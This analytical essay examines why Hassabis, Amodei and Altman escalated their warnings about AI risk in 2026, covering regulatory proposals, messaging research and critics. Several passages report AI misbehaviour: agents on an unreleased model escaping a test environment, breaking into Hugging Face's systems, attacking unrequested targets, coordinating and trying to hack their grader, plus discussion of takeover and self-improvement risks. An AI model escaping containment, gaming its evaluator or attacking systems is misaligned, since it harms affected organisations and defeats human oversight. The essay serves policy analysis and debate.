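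Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Companies would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

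By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Hassabis had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in writing two months before Amodei's essay on pacing, so it is hard to argue that he was just following others in September.

His plan doesn't fully address his worry about AI systems that improve themselves. The tests would take place before a model's release, and a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor. A slowdown might deal with that, but he didn't say what would trigger one.

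In the essay, Hassabis asked for far more than the 2023 statement had, at length and under his own name. Yet the essay never uses the word "extinction", and it ends with a "new golden age" of discovery. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes the proposal as specific about countermeasures "without being alarmist", which seems fair.

His change of role in August gave him more room to speak, whatever else lay behind it. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that it would free his time for the larger questions about AGI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, added that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on people outside the company. (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) pointed to late models, departing researchers and pressure from rivals.)

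On 12 September, the day Amodei's pacing essay came out, Hassabis wrote on X that it "points towards the right path forward". He said that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", and that this was also why DeepMind had recently proposed a standards body. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reproduces the post.

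Press reports counted Hassabis among the leaders who wanted to slow down. That reading is reasonable because slowing down was the point of Amodei's essay, but Hassabis did not use the word and promised nothing new. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Altman quickly pledged to match Amodei's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted that Hassabis had made no such commitment for DeepMind. Under Amodei's plan, the company hires the inspectors and they work inside it, while Hassabis wants them outside the company, under government oversight.

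### The causes he named

Hassabis cited cyberattacks more consistently than any other reason. In May he called Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, a good "warning shot across the bow" because it had caught businesses and governments unprepared. He used the same image when Axios interviewed him about his essay (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He added that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have such abilities and pose worse biological and nuclear threats.

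By October, Hassabis could cite incidents as well as abilities. AI agents had broken into several companies' networks, and he told a summit in Dublin that these break-ins were "early warning shots". The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reports him saying that the incidents had been fairly minor only because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". He thought major incidents could come within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems.

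Hassabis's explanation relies on new evidence, and outsiders can check the events behind it. Those events are good evidence that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for and that defences are weak, but weaker evidence about human extinction, and Hassabis did not claim otherwise. He presents them as an early, survivable version of something that could get much worse, so his argument depends on how fast the systems improve.

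He also pointed to the Trump administration's use of an export-control order in June to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" that Washington needed something sturdier than improvised orders.

The crackdown may have made the proposal easier to sell, but it can't have given Hassabis the idea. He had told Levin in May that he had ideas about regulation and would probably talk about them later in the year, and by July he had spent months briefing officials and rival companies. The Decoder suspected that the timing was a response to a recent open letter on job losses, which he didn't sign, but that letter can't have given him the idea either.

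In his September post, Hassabis gave no reason beyond calling the moment "critical". He linked the post to his July proposal, so he seems to have seen it as the same argument, not a new conclusion from the summer's hacks.

### A steady view, or a real change of emphasis?

Selective reporting could explain much of the apparent change in Hassabis's message. He nearly always discusses AI's promise and its danger together, so a journalist can make him sound cheerful or frightened by quoting only half of what he said. In Dublin in October 2026, he warned of major incidents and, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), also asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a tension between his warning and another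 of his remarks, that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

The two remarks conflict less than they seem to. Since at least 2025 Hassabis has wanted rules that can change quickly, and his July plan begins with voluntary tests because he wants proof that they work before they become law. People who fear bad rules or AI itself could support that approach. But he can't wait for the science to settle first, because by his own account the technology is moving faster than anyone's understanding of it.

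Selective reporting seems to explain most of Hassabis's apparent shift from danger towards benefits between 2023 and 2025, since he was already optimistic in 2023 and still worried in 2025. His message did change in 2026, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on how reporters quoted him. He said himself that he had chosen provocative words to create urgency, and he published a plan that included a possible slowdown.

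His forecasts for AGI also moved closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces them from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to two or three years away in October. Reports disagree about some of the figures in between, but he confirmed the direction when he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". If the middle of each range is a fair guide, he thought in December that the world had about seven and a half years to prepare for AGI, and ten months later about two and a half. That would be reason enough to warn more loudly about the risks, even if he thought AGI no more dangerous than before.

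## Why did Dario Amodei write first about benefits and then about dangers?

Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, before he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on AI's benefits, in October 2024. He opened that essay by saying that he thought and talked about the risks a lot. The essay was an exception to his usual focus on risk, so his return to the dangers fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, needs less explanation than a change from optimism to fear would.

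Amodei has also written more than Altman or Hassabis about how people should talk about AI, so he is the best case for the framing explanation.

### Why he had said little about the benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons for having said so little about what AI could do for people. One is that he thought his time was better spent warning about risks, because people's actions could greatly change them, while market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he said.

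He also worried that AI companies that dwell on the benefits of their own technology can come across as propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the downsides. He disliked the grandiosity of leaders who talk about life after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. And he thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the subject less seriously.

Amodei's worries about propaganda and science fiction are about how listeners react, so the framing explanation fits them well. His argument about leverage doesn't depend on wording, because it would hold even if the public believed everything he said. His dislike of grandiosity is partly a matter of taste, but he also thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own.

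He doesn't mention anything that had overturned these reasons. He writes that people need something to fight for, and that fear is not enough of a motive because "we need hope as well". He also wanted to correct people who had concluded from his warnings that he was a pessimist or a "doomer". Both are good reasons to write the essay, but they would have been just as good a year earlier, so they don't explain the timing. He also told readers that he and Anthropic would probably go on talking a lot about risks, so he wasn't announcing a new tone.

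Most of the essay is a forecast. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and considers what would limit it, such as slow experiments, missing data and the laws of physics. In biology, he estimates that major discoveries, such as a new way to edit genes, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

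He used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asked what a national security adviser should fear if such a country suddenly appeared. He had written in the first essay that the capable copies might cure diseases, and he now wrote that they might take over the world. He was describing good and bad outcomes of the same predicted technology, which is fairly good evidence that his underlying view of it had not changed much.

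### His answer to being called a doomer, July 2025

Between the two essays, Amodei explained why he had become louder. In July 2025, Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, reminded him of several recent provocations, including his warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and asked, "What's gotten into you?" Amodei answered that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say what he believed "more forcefully, more publicly" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Later he said that he speaks louder when he worries that work on the risks is not keeping pace with the technology.

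Amodei says directly that he began talking more loudly about the danger because it was nearer. His explanation is mostly not about framing. Like Hassabis, he could talk more loudly about the danger without thinking it any more likely.

Amodei admitted that his sense of timing could be wrong. He saw a 20 to 25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years. If that happened, his warnings would look silly, and he said he was fine with people making fun of him.

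The word "doomer" made Amodei angry because of his father, who died in 2006 after a long illness. Within three or four years, the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei had been studying physics. He moved to biology partly because of the death, and later to AI because the problems of biology seemed too complicated for people to solve unaided. He resented strangers saying he wanted to slow things down when a faster cure might have saved his father.

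The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* presents the death as a driving force behind his stance. The death is good evidence that he wants the benefits soon and understands the harm that delay does. But it can't explain why he grew louder in 2025, because by then he had known about the later cure for many years.

Amodei also told Kantrowitz that he was warning "so that we don't have to slow down", because the field could keep moving if companies invested in safety early enough. But if models became much more powerful and the methods for controlling them did not improve, he would want to slow down a lot. He said this more than a year before his September 2026 essay on pacing, so he can't have invented the condition to justify that essay.

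He then attacked people on both sides of him. He accused those who claim to know that nobody can build AI safely of talking "gobbledygook". He was just as hard on people with $20 trillion of capital who wanted no regulation for ten years and claimed that anyone worried about safety was after control. Although he wanted a more thoughtful debate, his own language was rather heated, and he called both positions "intellectually and morally unserious".

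### The case for sober warnings, January 2026

Axios, which saw *The Adolescence of Technology* before publication, reported that Amodei wrote the 38-page essay to jar others and provoke a public debate. Near the end, Amodei writes that he has always tried to tell the truth about AI and is now doing so more explicitly and urgently. He also wanted rules for how to startle people.

He sets out three such rules: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. Doomerism is usually a disparaging word for the belief that AI disaster is likely or inevitable, but Amodei extends it to cover thinking about the risks "in a quasi-religious way". In this wider sense, how likely a person thinks disaster is doesn't determine whether they are guilty of doomerism.

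Amodei's rule about uncertainty requires people to admit that powerful AI may come much later than he expects, and that some of the dangers may never appear. His rule about intervention is that laws should be simple and burden companies as little as possible. He accepts that much stronger action may one day be necessary, but he wants stronger evidence of imminent danger first.

Amodei bases these rules on his reading of the debate's recent history. He thinks that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. They sounded like religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and the issue became culturally polarized and then gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, opportunity rather than risk was driving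 many political decisions, even though the world was closer to real danger. He concludes that people should give sober, factual warnings that can survive changes in political fashion.

Amodei's explanation is plausible, since loud supporters can hurt a cause. But he names none of the people he blames and quotes none of their messages. He also gives a competing explanation in the same essay, where he says that AI is worth "literally trillions of dollars per year" and that this makes restraint very hard. If the money would have turned politicians against regulation anyway, more measured language in 2023 would not have prevented it.

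Anthropic's record is consistent with both explanations. In a footnote, Amodei says the company took the same cautious, evidence-based approach whether talk of risk was popular or unpopular. Yet he also complains that American policymakers had largely rejected even its seemingly common-sense proposals, including limits on chip exports. So sober warnings did badly in the same years, either because sensational ones had already put the audience off or because the audience would never have listened.

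The modest approach had some success. By June 2026, Amodei could point to laws in California, New York and Illinois, all backed by Anthropic, that require AI developers to disclose more about safety. These laws are decent evidence that a company can get a small request into law. But a small request is easier to grant whatever the tone, so we can't tell from these laws whether Anthropic's tone helped.

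Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seemed very concerned about AI, which gave him some hope. If he is right about the public, the backlash he describes was mainly among politicians. The alarming messages of 2023 may have failed with them but worked on voters, which would make the lesson of those years much less clear.

### The objection that he caricatures the pessimists

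In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises much of Amodei's essay but calls its history of the backlash false. He blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by people with political power and money at stake, whom he considers far more sensational than the people they attack. He also blames the passage of time, because people tend to decide that the warning was overblown when they are still alive.

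Still, thezvi agrees with Amodei that some people worried about AI overreached. He thinks the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and says that several proposals for regulation set their thresholds for computing power too low. The two disagree about whether this overreach caused the backlash, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause letter.

The other complaint from thezvi is that "restraint means no one hears what you are saying". Amodei discusses the possibility of an AI takeover under the heading "autonomy risks", which thezvi thinks makes the warning easy to ignore for people who would prefer not to listen. The complaint is fair about the heading but less fair about the text under it, where Amodei writes more than once about AI systems that might decide to exterminate humanity. A reader who skims the 38 pages could easily miss those passages.

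One example lets us check the charge of caricature. Amodei writes that the usual pessimistic argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his company's researchers find that models are psychologically much more complicated. In reply, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who says that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use the single-goal version because it is easier to explain.

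The critics are right about this example, since an argument that works equally well with a hundred goals doesn't assume that an AI has only one. But their point doesn't refute Amodei's broader objection. He thinks abstract reasoning about an AI's incentives can't prove that disaster is inevitable, however many goals the AI has. Many of the people he is criticizing, though, don't claim to have proved that.

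Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose critique thezvi recommends, is one of them. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. He agrees with the essay's core message that AI poses massive risks, and agrees that some people argue for high risk in unreasonable and sensational ways. But he objects that Amodei conflates believing the risk is high with arguing for it in those ways, as if a high estimate were itself a sign of quasi-religious thinking. He thinks Amodei would do better to answer the most careful people who believe the risk is high, some of whom work on alignment at Anthropic.

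Amodei's own estimate of the risk makes the label "doomer" look odd. In June 2026 he stood by a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse, according to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript of a Bloomberg interview. He and Greenblatt are estimating different events, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But both think the chance of an enormous disaster is far higher than the risk anyone would accept on a flight. They disagree mainly about what to do, and perhaps about what tone to take.

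Greenblatt also asks Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what is possible with so little political will. This distinction matters for the framing explanation because Amodei says that extreme demands cause a backlash. When he makes a modest request, readers can't tell whether he thinks it would be enough or is just all he can get. In January he called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and in September he proposed slowing it. He says events changed his mind, but that is harder to prove because he openly adjusts his requests to his audience.

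### "Prophet of doom", June 2026

The Bloomberg interview also has the passage that comes closest to a reply. Emily Chang asked Amodei whether he still thought that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. He answered that his message was "definitely not 'doom is coming'" and complained that people cut his remarks down to three seconds and leave out the solutions. Earlier, he had said that swinging between "I'm not worried" and panic was a hallmark of immature decision-making, and that leaders should respond to danger as calmly as a surgeon.

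His answers were about jobs and about living under pressure, and neither addresses the charge that he had misdescribed the pessimists. His complaint about clips is also a problem for his own strategy, because if most people only ever see three seconds of a warning, the careful qualifications in a long essay won't reach them.

Some of Amodei's positioning did reach readers. According to thezvi, who disliked this portrayal, a social media summary of the January essay that was viewed three million times presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a positioning statement for Anthropic.

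The same month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had warned about job losses to give policymakers and businesses the best chance to adapt, and was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He supported this by proposing remedies, including wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paying jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These proposals are some evidence that he wanted a response, because someone who only wanted attention could have given the frightening number without them.

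Amodei was writing about employment, but the same purpose could also explain a warning about catastrophe. It also makes the warnings hard to evaluate. If the disaster never comes, he may have been wrong, or people may have listened to him and prevented it. To claim that his warning helped prevent it, he would have to show what someone did differently because of it.

### What would show that sober warnings persuade better?

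Researchers could test Amodei's claim fairly directly by writing a sober and a sensational version of the same facts and policy request, then giving each reader one version at random. They would measure fear, support for the request, and trust in the writer, because a frightening text might make readers feel more threatened but less inclined to believe its author. The readers should include people who work on policy, since Amodei thinks the damage occurred among them.

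Even a good experiment of this kind could not show that sensational warnings caused the politics of 2025, though it could show that such warnings put readers off. A backlash involves opponents who organize, reply and lobby, often for months, and a volunteer who reads one article alone would not be exposed to that activity.

Most of the available evidence is about which dangers to mention, and much less is about tone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives.

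That is a good reason not to lead with extinction when trying to mobilize the public. But it is weak evidence for or against Amodei's rule, because a calm paragraph about extinction might do just as badly as a lurid one.

Neuroscience News describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern, although people remained more worried about present problems such as bias and disinformation. The stories didn't make people care less about those problems, which counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from real harm. These results are compatible with the smaller test, because a message can affect people but do so less than another message would.

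Two other studies could measure the effect of alarming material, but their designs are not suited to comparing a sober warning with a sensational one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles. The researchers included one "Doomsday" packet, which emphasized severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. The other packets varied whether the language made AI sound human, so none was a calmer version of the same warning.

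*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a science book talk at Harvard that March, taken before and after the talk. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are not typical voters. Because everyone heard the same talk, a change in their answers could not show whether a milder speaker would have done better.

The most recent evidence comes from the consultancy Engagious, whose *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious found a story in favour of safety guardrails that worked with all four groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves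 on to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then reaches future catastrophe. Focus groups are better for finding a promising message than for proving that it works, but this result agrees with the larger message tests about where to start.

Amodei's January essay follows almost the opposite order, starting with AI systems that might take over the world and reaching the economy only in the fourth of its five categories. The order may not have mattered much, because few ordinary voters would read a 38-page essay, and he was writing largely for policymakers and executives, who may respond differently.

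He would also have trouble following both the Engagious script and his own rules. The story that worked best mentions data centres in its opening, but Amodei thinks public hostility to them largely expresses wider economic anxieties, and that worry about the water AI uses is misguided. To be as persuasive as possible, he might have to begin with a complaint he believes is mostly mistaken, which would break his rule about sober, fact-based warnings.

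## What new evidence do the leaders say made them louder in 2026?

In January 2026, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments did anything drastic about AI. By June, he thought some of that evidence existed. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" within a few months, and he asked for much stricter regulation than Anthropic had supported before. In September, he asked the whole industry to slow down and gave two more reasons, both from that summer. Altman, who had often explained why people would cope, agreed with him and named one of the same reasons.

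Both men are offering the new-evidence explanation, and outsiders can check a good part of it.

### Why Anthropic had asked for so little

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. It also supported limits on chip exports and better data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei admits these measures were "not enough" and gives two reasons why Anthropic didn't ask for more.

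One was political. Anthropic suspected that AI would change the world as deeply as nuclear weapons had changed geopolitics, but anyone who judged it by what it could do at the time saw something more like a new app or a cryptocurrency. So most policymakers and companies wanted to leave it alone.

The other was that Anthropic didn't know what form the dangers would take. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written too early might make companies do a lot of pointless paperwork and still fail to cover whatever turned out to be dangerous.

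He says Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary safety rules. A company that commits to a rigid list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, then discover that the list left out some of the biggest risks. The company can change its own rules much more easily than legislators can change a law.

These two reasons partly conflict. If nobody knew how to write a good law, asking for transparency was correct, and Amodei calls it "the right approach at that time". But he also says such measures "felt like all that was possible", which suggests that Anthropic wanted more and asked for less because it expected to lose. In that case, new evidence about AI would matter mainly because it made politicians easier to persuade.

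Amodei's main example of new evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities Hassabis had called a warning shot. Amodei said it showed that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI systems acting on their own "may not be far behind".

He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He did not ask anyone to slow down. He thought AI might one day need to be handled like nuclear material, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

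Mythos was better evidence for some of this than for the rest. A model with its abilities is plainly dangerous in the wrong hands, so the case for testing models for cyberattacks was strong. But we can't tell from its abilities whether a model would attack anyone without instructions. Amodei was still only predicting that kind of danger in June, about a month before he had a real example.

### A swarm and a speed-up

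In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave this incident as one of his two causes for alarm. He was disturbed by the agents' behavior. He wrote that they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system evaluating them.

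Amodei conceded that the incident hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but he worried about what a more capable swarm with the same inclinations would do. He expected the damage to grow if capabilities kept growing and the agents' aims stayed as far from human intentions as they had been in July. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that would be far short of human extinction, but he expected the potential damage to keep rising afterward.

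The weakest step is the assumption that the agents' aims would stay the same, since OpenAI had strong reasons to fix whatever had gone wrong. Amodei answers that people shouldn't treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO blamed the Anthropic incidents partly on broken training environments that the company had not fully filtered out. He also admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, so the company will struggle to show that it has removed a fault. These admissions make his account more believable because they embarrass his company.

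The other cause he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. He wrote that, unchecked, this recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The incident suggested that companies couldn't reliably control the agents they already had, and the acceleration would give them less time to learn how before stronger ones arrived.

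He proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Infobae reports that he also suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

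Anthropic committed only to the step on evaluators. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits on speed depend on the whole industry acting together. Hassabis and Altman supported the essay, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, endorsed it in three words.

### Would a pause have helped in 2023?

If new evidence changed Amodei's mind, he should be able to explain why slowing down was wrong before he had that evidence. He did not sign the 2023 pause letter, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then".

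Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents in the world, and weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. If a model can't deceive anyone, researchers can't learn much from it about why models deceive or how to stop them. He compares studying deception in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

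Amodei calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them to advance alignment. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he also wants to use the time to improve operations, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

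The idea behind this is sensible. A slowdown is likely to cost companies money and may reduce a country's lead over rivals, so the industry probably can't have many. If it can have only one, it should come when researchers can learn the most in a month.

But the argument covers only research that requires capable models, and plenty of other work could have started in 2023. Theorists could have studied why a system might pursue goals nobody gave it, which Altman was already writing about in 2015. Engineers could have worked on securing test environments. The July incident began with an escape from a test environment, so some of that security work might well have been useful three years later.

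Lawmakers may have had even more to gain, because they need an early start. In his June essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act and that the measures governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology. The transparency laws he preferred didn't require lawmakers to know in 2023 which dangers to write about, because he chose transparency as a way to learn what the dangers were. California's law came only in 2025, and if the industry had moved more slowly, the models would have been weaker when it arrived.

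Amodei also says in September that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", but he doesn't explain why it would have been less good three years earlier. Saying that a six-month pause in 2023 "made little sense" is too strong, though its drawbacks might still have outweighed its benefits.

### What Altman said had changed

Altman began talking about slowing down before Amodei's essay came out. In late July he said on a podcast that the industry might have to go slower to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities, according to OKdiario. He worried that a slowdown would look like collusion between companies or an attempt to bend regulation in their favour. He also said the Hugging Face break-in was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally.

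On 11 September, the day before Amodei published, Sam Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that he didn't think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without making more progress on alignment and on monitoring and understanding its models. Asked why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

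Altman attributed most of this change to the incident. In remarks to Fortune that appear in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he called it the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy. He remembered thinking, "Okay, we're in a different league now." Mint reports that OpenAI reconsidered its approach partly because the agents were able to find one another and coordinate. Altman also said that no laboratory had solved alignment, and that he got nervous when he heard rumours of people who thought they had solved it well enough to keep training.

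Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) credits an unreleased OpenAI system with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow, and says Altman had not expected such an advance so soon. By 14 September he was writing on X that "the trajectory of progress has steepened", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026).

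Those posts include his best explanation of why he now wanted different rules. He wrote that the safety frameworks companies had developed years earlier were "good for that moment" but dealt mainly with the release of finished models. OpenAI now also wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before major training runs it expected to raise capabilities significantly. The July incident supports this reasoning well, because the agents were using a model OpenAI had not released, and a rule about releases could not have stopped them.

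He did much less to reconcile his alarm in September with his earlier calm. When Shontell asked how he felt about the future of AI, he said he had had "almost a decade" to get ready for this. Mint quotes him as saying that if safety ever required a decision against investors' interests, he would be happy to apologize to them and add, "We told you all along this moment might happen." He presented his alarm as something he had expected and did not describe it as a change of mind.

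That is a fair description of his 2015 posts and his February 2023 post. It fits less well with December 2024, when he expected AGI to "matter much less" than people thought, or with *The Gentle Singularity*. His September posts mention neither. He could have argued that he had always thought the worst danger would come from superintelligence, and that superintelligence was now close. He came close to saying this when he told Fortune that quibbling over the definition of AGI can make people "lose the magnitude of what's happening", though he had played down that magnitude himself in 2024.

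Altman still offered some reassurance. According to Mint, he said that Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, was not an existential threat and that people could stay in control even as AI approached superintelligence. He called a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable, and said OpenAI had never taken such a risk. The new evidence seems to have changed his view of how OpenAI should build its next models more than his view of the danger from models already in use.

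### Does the evidence explain the change?

The dates fit the leaders' explanations. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before Amodei wrote his June essay, and Altman was talking about a slowdown within weeks of the incident. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, more than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of its own models going out of control from "very low" to "low" that August, according to The Indian Express.

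Amodei had also said, a year before the incident, that he would want to slow down if AI capabilities advanced faster than people's ability to control them. And he almost certainly could not have arranged for a rival's agents to misbehave.

Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Oreskovic reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Infobae argues that Amodei's essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him.

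Alberto thinks the resignation made safety concerns mainstream, and he calls the essay's timing "impeccable". But the resignation expressed a researcher's judgment about the companies, and it added little to what their own reports had already shown about how the agents behaved. If Amodei published because of the resignation, he was responding more to public pressure than to new evidence. But the resignation can't explain Altman's remarks in July, and he wrote on 12 September that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

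A leader can also respond to real evidence that happens to serve his interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares.

The extinction statement is a bigger problem for the explanation, because all three leaders signed it three years before Mythos and the swarm. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that even in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that threatened millions, or misbehave in ways that "could even threaten humanity itself". Someone who expects that shouldn't be greatly surprised when a small version of it arrives, so it shouldn't change their beliefs very much.

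Amodei's public estimate of the risk doesn't show a change either. In September, Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave Amodei's probability of doom as 10 to 25%, the same range he had stood by in June. She may have been repeating an old figure, and the range is so wide that his private estimate could have doubled without leaving it.

But people who have long expected a danger can still be surprised by how soon it comes, and behave differently once it is close. Amodei and Altman both say that progress sped up, and both changed what they asked for, while their descriptions of the worst case hardly changed. New evidence is therefore a good explanation of why they asked for a slowdown in 2026, but it can't explain why they first feared a catastrophe.

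Some critics think the evidence calls for more than Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had first compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After Amodei's November essay, Häggström decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The events of the summer had convinced him that companies needed more time, but he still believed that people could build AI safely.

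### Has AI really sped up its own development?

The claim about speed is harder for outsiders to check than the account of the incident, because much of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmarks with previously unreported company data. Its best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company writes of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and adds that it is not inevitable.

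Writing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes 16 weeks, and half of that time goes into writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the project now takes nine weeks, one for the code and eight for the rest. That is only about 1.8 times as fast, assuming the extra code is as useful as the old.

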